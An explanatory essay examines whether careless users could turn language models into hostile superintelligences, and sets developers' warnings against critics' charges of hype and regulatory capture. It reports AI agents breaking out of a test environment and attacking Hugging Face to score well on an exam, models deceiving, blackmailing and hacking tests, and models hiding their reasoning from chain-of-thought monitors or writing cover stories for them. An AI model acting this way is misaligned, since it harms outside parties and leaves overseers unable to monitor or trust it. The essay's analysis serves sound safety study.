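# Could careless users turn language models into malevolent superintelligences? The claim, its critics and its effect on developer policy

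## What the claim says and what its words mean

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies offer them as assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some developers also warn about them. As early as 2019, OpenAI withheld the code of its GPT-2 model because, as Robitzski (2019) reported, its researchers feared misuse. The warnings have grown more severe as the programs have become more capable. The strongest version is that careless users could turn a language model into a malevolent superintelligence, a machine hostile to people and far more capable than they are, and that developers must therefore restrict what users do. Critics answer that such warnings advertise the product, keep rivals out of the market and give companies a reason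 to police their customers.

Whether the warning makes sense depends first on how such a program works, because people can affect it in two quite different ways.

### Text that passes and training that lasts

Jason Rohrer, a game designer who built the chatbot service Project December on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, explained how a language model predicts words on CodeNewbie, a podcast for programmers. Given an unfinished sentence about a hungry person who has gone into the kitchen to peel something, the model assigns each of the some 50,000 words in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Banana gets a high probability, apple and orange somewhat lower ones, and tennis shoe one close to zero. During training, the developer's software compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word more likely next time.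 After training on a vast amount of text, the weights encode much of what people have written about, including recipes and villains. Developers then train the model further so that it answers like a helpful assistant instead of only continuing the user's text.

Using a finished model normally doesn't change its weights. The user types a prompt, which together with the conversation so far makes up the context, the text from which the model predicts its reply. Context can change a reply completely, but only while it is there. Rohrer's software had to send the conversation back to GPT-3 for every new reply, and when the conversation outgrew the space available, the oldest lines dropped out. A user who had given her name at the start could find ten minutes later that the chatbot no longer had it. Current models accept far longer contexts, but text still stops influencing replies once it is removed.

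Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation with that copy of the model. Typing into a chat window does not change the weights, though a company may later train on what its users typed. Developers fine-tune their own models, some customers do it through a developer's paid service, and anyone with the equipment can fine-tune a model whose weights are published.

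### Hostile, misused, misaligned, superintelligent

"Malevolent" here means disposed to harm people across many situations, whoever is asking and whatever the subject. This definition doesn't require a model to have feelings. A model that writes a murderer's monologue on request has produced hostile text, but that doesn't make it malevolent.

Harm can also come from a model with no such disposition. Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps to carry out. Misalignment is when a model pursues or favours things its developers and users did not want. Both matter more when the model is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An agent can take an action, process the result and take another, for hours, so a mistake that would only have produced a bad sentence in a chat can delete a file or send a message.

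Rediff (2025) defines superintelligence as machines more intelligent than the smartest humans. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* defines it more strictly, as AI that far surpasses the best human minds across virtually all domains. The stricter definition is the useful one here because the fear is of a system that people could not outwit in any field, and a program that beats everyone at chess falls far short of that.

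### Four statements in one

The strong claim is that a model can become hostile, that it can be far more capable than people, that users' behavior determines whether this happens, and that developers must therefore restrict users.

Any of the first three could be true without the others. A hostile model may be too weak to do much harm, and a highly capable one with no hostility may still do great damage in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. The claim depends most on the statement about users, which is also the least obvious. Capability comes from the data, computing power and methods that a developer puts into training. A clever prompt or a good set of tools can draw out more of the capability already in the weights, but it does not add to the weights. So the claim can sensibly mean, at most, that a careless user turns a system hostile after its developer has made it superintelligent, not that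 the user makes an ordinary chatbot superintelligent.

One possible exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own more capable successors, so using a model does eventually produce a stronger one. But that research needs a developer's computers, and the people who could be careless with it are mostly the developer's own staff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The company conceded that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

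The last statement, about restrictions, does not follow from the other three alone. Someone who accepts those three still has to show that limits on users would catch the dangerous conduct and that changing the model would not work better.

### Three warnings that sound alike

Talk of careless users runs together three things that a user might do.

A user may change the model's character, usually called its persona. Rohrer's service offered Samantha, a warm companion, and C41N, an "evil AI" that talked about destroying the human cockroaches in its way. Both ran on GPT-3, and a few lines of introductory text gave each its character. C41N had no tools, and it ended with the conversation. Rohrer told *The Register*, according to Futurism, that the idea of these chatbots being dangerous seemed "laughable". By his account, OpenAI worried that people would follow a chatbot's advice about suicide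 or about how to vote, not that a machine would go rogue.

A user may also direct an obedient model to do harm. For example, someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers asks for attack code, and the model supplies code that works. The model does harm because it obeys, not because it has turned hostile, and the user is acting deliberately rather than carelessly. This kind of misuse was OpenAI's stated worry over GPT-2. It was still part of the company's case four years later, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee he was concerned that people might abuse AI tools to manipulate others, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

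Finally, a user may give an agent goals and powers that it handles badly. For example, an employee might tell an agent to free up space on the company's server, and the agent might delete the only backups. *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype*, an ITWeb opinion article by a sceptic about superintelligence, warns that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm even if it has no ambitions. The best-known case so far involved a developer instead of a user. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's own agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. In an X post quoted by Common Dreams, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, wrote that "the AI itself was the attacker" and that it had hacked the company because that was the easiest way to do well on an exam.

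These are different problems with different remedies. A company that worries about character will look at how firmly training fixes the assistant's persona, one that worries about criminals will want to know who its customers are, and one that worries about agents will limit their permissions. Evidence for one warning does little to support the others. The problems do overlap somewhat, and the overlap is growing. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the line between misuse and autonomous misbehaviour is starting to blur as models work alone for longer. If a thief sent an agent to steal one file and it went on to attack ten other firms unasked, that would be both misuse and autonomous misbehaviour, while a villainous persona in a chat window would be neither.

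### Who has said what

The full version, which joins all four statements and gives users the decisive role, is hard to attribute to any named person. It is mostly a summary of weaker claims.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment or even the extinction of humanity. They attributed the danger to the lack of a method for steering such a system, since existing methods rely on human supervision and people would not be able to supervise something much smarter than themselves. According to The Washington Times, they proposed giving a research team four years to find a method. They did not ask for limits on customers. In a later statement, which Rediff reported in November 2025, OpenAI also put the duty on whoever releases the system, saying that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align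 and control them.

The warnings of autumn 2026 are blunter but have the same structure, and none of them makes the public's conduct the cause. In September several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026), who thinks they are wrong, describes the danger they had in mind as systems too capable for anyone to control. Two months later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang asked the industry to depart from its default path, according to Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

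The closest argument to the strong claim is older and more hypothetical. It comes from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a theoretical paper by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, whose lead author worked at Anthropic. They suppose that a language model is basically a predictor of what text the world would contain. A prompt is then evidence about who probably wrote the text and what comes next. They point out that the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was a pair of top human players in 1990, but almost certainly a computer in 2022. If someone prompts a powerful model for text that people are unlikely to produce soon, such as a complete solution to AI safety dated one year ahead, the most likely author may be a deceptive future AI that published it to manipulate readers. The model would then output its best guess at what such an AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues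 mostly work on the assumption that reading the result is always fatal.

Carelessness is a risk because a powerful model is expensive to train but easy to prompt. Even if one team is careful, others with equally good models may accidentally get them to predict a malign superintelligence. A curious member of the careful team might do the same by asking about his great-grandchildren or about stock prices in the year he plans to retire. The precautions listed in the paper include "simple filters" that stop obviously unsafe inputs from reaching a model.

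This resembles the strong claim in combining hostile output, careless prompting and control over inputs, but it differs in important ways. The hostility belongs to the imagined author of the text the model is predicting, and it ends when the prompt is removed. The model need not be superintelligent. The paper compares it to a human researcher doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence, whom it would also be unwise to trust. The careless people are mainly rival developers and insiders. The argument also assumes that a model is purely a predictor, and Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether this remains true after developers train a model further on human feedback, as they do with every commercial assistant.

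### How capable the systems are

The statement about capability has gained more support than the other three. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Reports from the following days that call the result unverified are therefore out of date, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes that there is still no conventional explanation that a mathematician could read.

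Alpöge says he directed the work towards a promising approach and Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics, according to the summary in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other results from the same ten days and likewise reports that people across the field still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

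Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, wrote on 22 November that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. On the same day, Wang said only that it "is arriving", and named specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation as the remaining obstacles. The experts in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) also treat it as still to come, perhaps as soon as 2027. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, however, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming, and Newport wrote ten weeks before the proof that the companies are many key innovations away from it. The proof does not refute Newport, since mathematics is only one field, but it makes his confidence harder to share.

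NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces a reply to Musk from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who called it a strange sort of superintelligence that still cannot drive a car anywhere, a task most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours. This is a fair objection to the word "superintelligence", but only a partial one, because driving depends as much on perception and control as on intellect. OpenAI's own figures are stronger evidence against Musk, because they cover intellectual tasks in the field that developers have most reason to automate. Kahn reports that, according to the company's September post, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little of their high-level planning.

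So no one has established that any existing system far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and NDTV adds that there is no agreed threshold for judging whether one does. Current systems have uneven abilities. Pachocki says they have superhuman skill at breaking into and out of computer systems, but by OpenAI's figures they often still need a person's help to complete a day of research. This unevenness does little to weaken the warnings about misuse and badly supervised agents, because a model can do serious harm with one superhuman skill even if it is worse at other tasks.

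## Why some researchers at AI developers fear catastrophic misuse

People who fear catastrophic misuse think a model could give someone who wants to kill a great many people an ability that would otherwise take years to acquire. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses both this fear and the fear that machines will turn on people by themselves in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine a country of some 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing around 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. The country might be hostile, or it might follow instructions as "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists could use to become far more destructive.

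He writes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects, and that some or all of the dangers may never materialise. He also calls the odds good if people act decisively and carefully. But he thinks AI of this kind could be only a year or two away, and that it would be absurd not to plan for it.

### From rare skill to common skill

The fear of mercenaries rests on a chain of six claims, and any of them could be false.

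The fear starts from the claim that lack of skill has so far limited mass harm. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its earlier attempts to spread anthrax failed. The claim would be false if the main obstacle had instead been something like fear of arrest or a lack of materials, equipment or patience. A model can explain every step of a procedure without supplying the ingredients. This objection is much weaker for attacks on computers, which require little besides skill and a connection.

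The next premise is that people with the skill have rarely wanted to use it for killing. Becoming a virologist takes years, and someone who finishes has a career and colleagues to lose. If skilled people often did want to kill, the danger would already exist and a model would add less to it. But mass attacks may be rare either because the people who want to carry them out can't, or because hardly anyone, skilled or not, wants to. The argument depends on the first explanation, and the small number of attacks is consistent with both.

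A model must also be able to pass the skill on. Amodei envisions systems that would work on a task for days or weeks and ask for clarification when they needed it, so a user who didn't understand the work could still commission it. This claim fails if the model reliably refuses, or if its help doesn't carry over to laboratory work. Researchers try to measure that carry-over as uplift. According to Amodei's November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

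The number of users is another reason for concern. If one person in ten million wants to cause mass death, a service with 500 million users has about 50 such customers, and each can get the same expert help. Some users do have bad intentions. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on the misuse of its model Claude for cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and work close to weapons. But most criminals want money or information, so the number of fraudsters is weak evidence of how many customers want to start an epidemic. The claim would be false if those few stayed away or if the developer caught them. If they moved to a model with open weights, they would still be dangerous, but restricting the commercial service would no longer help much.

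Some of the harm is also irreversible, because nobody can withdraw a contagious pathogen the way a developer can withdraw a faulty model. Society normally learns to manage a new technology by correcting for accidents after they happen. This works tolerably well for recoverable harms, since banks can refund stolen money and companies can restore a server from a backup, but it fails if the first accident is a catastrophe. A model most plausibly supplies the missing skill in computer crime, where victims can repair much of the damage, and less plausibly in biology, where the damage is hardest to repair but skill is only one of several obstacles. Attacks on power grids or hospitals fall between the two, because software can carry out the attack and people can die before anyone repairs the damage.

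On this argument, restrictions must come before proof of the danger, since the proof might be the catastrophe itself. Amodei is more cautious about legal restrictions. In January he called voluntary precautions by companies a "no-brainer" but wanted governments to keep to limited rules, because regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks, and "there is some chance they are right". He wrote that stronger laws should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Whether precautions are voluntary or required by law matters less to customers than to companies, because customers can't opt out of Anthropic's voluntary precautions when Claude refuses their requests.

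Restricting language models before the danger is proven would be a mistake if smaller incidents reliably gave warning first, or if the restrictions did more harm than they could be expected to prevent. It would also be a mistake if the restrictions mostly stopped honest users. There are far more biologists than poisoners, and a biologist with a legitimate question is likely to type much the same words as a poisoner would.

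### An agent that is hard to stop

The argument so far assumes that the model obeys, but some researchers also fear that a capable agent may pursue a bad goal, from its user or its training, and that people may then be unable to stop it.

Amodei reaches his own view by rejecting both the claim that models can't turn against people and the claim that they inevitably will. Supporters of the first claim say that developers train models to do what humans ask, so murderous impulses have no source in a model, just as they have none in a robot vacuum cleaner. He answers that models have already shown deception, blackmail, scheming and cheating by hacking software environments, and that training is more like growing something than building it. Supporters of the second claim say that power helps with almost any task, so a model that practises enough tasks will learn to seek power in general and eventually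 take it from people. Amodei calls this a vague conceptual argument that its supporters mistake for proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives and personas from the text they learn from. Later training is thought mostly to select among them.

Amodei's own argument is more modest. He argues that training produces strange behaviour for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and that some will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps on a very large one. A model trained on many stories about machines rebelling might come to expect that it will rebel too. Another might reason from the way people treat animals that exterminating people is justified, or decide that it is in a video game where the goal is to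 defeat all other players. These conjectured cases all begin in training, and none involves a careless user. The argument would be false if strange behaviour stayed brief and inconsistent as models improved, but Amodei expects it to become more coherent because longer tasks require more coherence.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closer to the strong claim about users. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September 2026, he writes that an agent which someone has explicitly trained and instructed to do harm is "likely to cross the scope of its operator's intent" and become more malicious than its operator wanted. But training an agent to do harm on purpose takes technical means and criminal intent, not carelessness. Pachocki cites no experiment to support "likely". His prediction would be false if agents trained for one kind of crime kept to that crime.

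To stop such an agent, people must first notice that something is wrong. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that recent models write out before they act. As long as the developer rewards only the result, not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive in training to hide a bad plan in its reasoning, so a monitor can catch it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can depend on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning.

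He has limited confidence in the training meant to reduce the need for monitoring. Rewarding good conduct works well on average, but it depends on how well training covered the situations the model later meets. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against tricking humans into helping them but did other things that violated the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. The alternative is to train a model on text that makes it think in well-meaning ways, but enough practice on very hard objectives can teach it to distort those thoughts to suit the objective.

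The last part of the argument is about speed and number: Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system running at 10 to 100 times human speed, which would multiply the hacking skill that models already have. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he estimated the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Events can't settle his prediction before the spring of 2027.

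The forecast has a gap, because a large model needs data-centre hardware and most hijacked home computers couldn't run one. The swarm could command a botnet while the model might still be on its developer's servers, where staff could switch it off. To be really hard to stop, it would have to copy its weights to other suitable machines or hide what it was doing until the damage was done. Whether it could copy its weights depends on data-centre security, and whether it could hide depends on monitoring, so Pachocki's doubts about monitoring support the argument more than the size of the botnet does.

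Equally capable defenders would weaken the case for fearing catastrophic misuse. Pachocki says the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. Kahn considers this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not entirely circular, since a trustworthy model could defend against an untrustworthy one. But someone has to determine whether a new model is trustworthy, and Pachocki says no laboratory can do this well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

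### Slowing down the developers

By the autumn of 2026 both men wanted to slow AI development, which would restrict developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, because AI has begun to help build its successors, which could make progress faster still, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned swarm can do. He proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He believes that spending even an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

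In "Perplexity and Intelligence", an essay of 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers commit not to cross common numerical limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. At each step through a test text, the evaluator records the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so a lower score is better and a perfect predictor would score zero.

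The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on test data drawn from OpenAI's own code. If these scores are natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely continuations. A later model reached about 0.76, or 2.1 continuations, and began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.7. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports his warning that a flood of fundamental advances in this kind of training could come as early as 2027, and that work on monitoring and alignment would probably not keep up.

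Perplexity has a serious weakness as a measure of capability, part of which Pachocki acknowledges. Reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period in ways that didn't lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki wants other measurements too, but he hasn't said what the first limit should be, and no other developer had agreed to one when he published.

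### Who agrees inside the companies

About 1,400 employees of leading AI laboratories have signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, according to the LessWrong post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*. The signers write that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. Someone can sign the letter without believing that catastrophe is likely or that misuse is the main danger, so the signatures are evidence of wide unease about the speed of AI development but of little else. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi adds that most signers want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and object only to an extreme acceleration beyond that.

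Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, went much further. He said that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Trent, who regards such warnings as Anthropic's marketing, reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, agreed with Coxon and put his own estimate of the risk above 10 per cent within ten years. Hubinger was also lead author on the 2023 paper about prompts that make a model imitate a hostile AI. His estimate is the considered judgement of someone who sees unreleased systems, but there are no past cases to base it on, and a colleague with the same information could reasonably give a very different number.

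*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, gives the most detailed account of staff opinion, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. It reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. The sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning altogether or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Pachocki had warned of this failure in September. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

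Some of these sources consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several fear that executives will put profit before safety. Two dozen people can't show what most employees think, and outsiders can't inspect the tests the sources describe. But neither company disputed their main point in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead". Mills notes that the internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, so the employees are alarmed about something short of superintelligence.

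### Misuse or loss of control

The people who issue these warnings differ in what they fear most. In January Amodei listed misuse and loss of control separately, and in November he still described them as problems with different remedies. For misuse, he proposed safeguards and testing, and for loss of control, careful training, a better view of what happens inside a model and a willingness to hold it back. Yet both reasons he gave in September for slowing down concern loss of control. Coxon's warning also concerns what the systems themselves might do. Pachocki expects the two risks to blur, but his main concerns are alignment and monitoring, which are remedies for systems that go wrong without anyone misusing them.

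Loss of control has therefore become the more prominent fear among these insiders, and it gives the least support to strict rules for the public. Mills reports that some of them would keep the best models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for particular fields. This is an effective precaution against terrorists as long as nobody steals the model, but it does far less to prevent loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models inside OpenAI's tests, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

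Amodei's list also includes the risk that a dictator or a rogue company might control the country of geniuses and use it to dominate everyone else. Pachocki similarly worries about a world in which a few people with a large computer can do what once took thousands of experts. Confining the strongest models to their developers would keep them from lone terrorists, but it could make this kind of misuse worse by leaving the models with the small group of people who, on this view, could do the most with them.

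## Why critics say the warnings serve the companies

The companies that warn about powerful models also sell them, and some of the precautions they favour would give them more control than they have now. Critics doubt that this is a coincidence. They say the warnings advertise the product, invite rules that only large firms can afford, justify restricting capable models to a few organisations, distract from harm already happening, and excuse the policing of private use. People often make these charges together, but the charges rest on different evidence and aren't always consistent. For example, critics have accused the same companies of wanting heavy regulation and of wanting hardly any.

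Even if the companies were shown to issue warnings for their own benefit, the danger could still be real, just as burglary is real even though locksmiths profit from the fear of it. The companies' motives matter most when outsiders can't check their claims. Hugging Face could confirm for itself that agents had attacked it, but outsiders can't inspect the internal tests that have alarmed so many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

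### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism that accepts a company's boasts but calls the effects bad instead of good. For instance, a critic who says that a social network can control its users' minds is repeating what the company tells advertisers. A Vice podcast applied the idea to predictions that AI will fire the world's nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips, and suggested that people who make such predictions are usually selling something.

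Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists, but the argument applies more directly to companies. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and customers and investors pay for power. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos to only about 40 organisations, for defensive computer security work. Fortune (2026) soon discussed what the restriction meant for Anthropic's position in the AI race and its rumoured stock market listing. Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing" that same month.

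Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and he has issued similar warnings. By September he had publicly agreed with Amodei that developers should slow down. According to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*, he also called it unacceptable to take a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody. He may still have been right in April, because a sincere warning can also be good marketing.

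If warnings are advertisements, companies should prefer dangers that make them look impressive, such as a model too clever to control, over dangers that make them look incompetent, such as a badly secured test computer. Both descriptions fit the Hugging Face attack. *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026), an opinion article that relays an investigation by the *New York Post*, cites the view of Abhi Kumar, the co-founder of a voice AI company, that the episode looked more like a failure to secure a testing environment than a machine waking up. The choice between these descriptions is therefore fair evidence for the charge that warnings are advertisements.

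Hussain goes further and suggests that the companies sequenced the summer's revelations as a publicity campaign. The dates don't support this very well. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, so the victim chose when the story broke. Nine days after that, Anthropic admitted that one of its models had attacked a real company it mistook for part of a test, and that another had produced malicious software that ended up in a public code library. Such admissions invite lawsuits, so they would be a costly way to get publicity.

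### Rules that only large firms can afford

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". According to 404 Media, he wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also mainly blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

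Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Anthropic took in $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a compulsory safety evaluation cost $2 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 per cent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million would spend 40 per cent.

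In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made the same accusation that month, saying the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were attempting regulatory capture. Meta was publishing the weights of its models at the time, and a licensing system would have threatened that business.

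The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company, and that Amodei published a rebuttal a week after the attack. Amodei's best point was that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, so most of the start-ups on whose behalf Sacks complained would never have to meet them.

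Research on regulatory capture complicates the charge further. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what capture would look like in the United States and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 named advocacy. The experts mostly feared an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others, whereas Sacks feared the reverse. These are informed suspicions rather than measurements of what companies have achieved, but they suggest that a captured AI policy could just as easily be lax.

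A company might want demanding rules for its rivals and comfortable ones for itself. An Associated Press report of September 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), comes closest to this criticism. Analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. OpenAI argues that independent auditors should check the laboratories if the government won't regulate them. Whoever chooses the auditors and writes their instructions will have considerable influence over the result. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That answers the suspicion that its interest in rules is new, but doesn't address who would write them.

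Hussain argues that once the leading companies define safety, costs will rise fastest for rivals, open-source projects and foreign entrants. The article gives no figures, and Amodei's September proposals would apply first to the leading developers, including his own company. The rules would apply to a challenger only once it caught up, but by then the incumbents would have written them. On this evidence, concern about who writes the standard is better founded than concern that paperwork will overwhelm start-ups.

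The critics have financial interests too. Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies. According to Hussain, Jensen Huang dismissed "doomsday narratives" on CBS. Huang runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he owns shares in Anthropic should discount Huang's dismissal for the same reason.

### Capable models in few hands

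The case for open weights can be made even if the warnings are sincere. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people with full access to a model can retrain it and use it for whatever they like, while everyone else gets a product with limits built in. This difference matters more as AI becomes more powerful, so someone who believes the warnings has more reason than a sceptic to object when a handful of companies keep the best models to themselves. Similarly, LeCun predicted in 2023 that a small number of companies would control AI if the campaign of fear succeeded.

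If this charge is right, companies that issue warnings should then release their models to large, established firms first. The release of Mythos fits, since Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first organisations to receive it, and Amazon also owns shares in Anthropic. But these firms maintain software on which much of the world depends, and early access lets them repair it sooner, which also protects their customers. Anthropic also told investors that limiting Mythos may have cost it revenue in the short term, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. A company can lose revenue and still gain influence, so the loss is stronger evidence against greed as the motive than against Howard's worry.

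Publishing weights is irreversible, which is a difficulty for Howard. If a commercial model turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Publication therefore makes sense only if the model adds little to what malicious people could already do, or if openness helps defenders at least as much as attackers. One arrangement between secrecy and publication is for a company to sell the general public access to a capable model but keep the weights. This spreads the benefits fairly widely, but the company can still cut people off.

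### Distant danger and present harm

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers. Her example was military AI, which armed forces already use to kill people. The AP added the environmental harm from data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking, and said that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than any of these.

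Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked at Google, argue more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both believe thinking machines are coming, and both make the products look more capable than they are. They say this distracts from present harms, as workers label data for low pay, companies take writers' and artists' work without permission, and officials hand decisions about people's lives to unreliable software. Their low estimate of what language models can do is harder to defend after the mathematical results of November 2026. Their complaint about distraction doesn't depend on that estimate, because low wages and surveillance are real problems however capable the models are.

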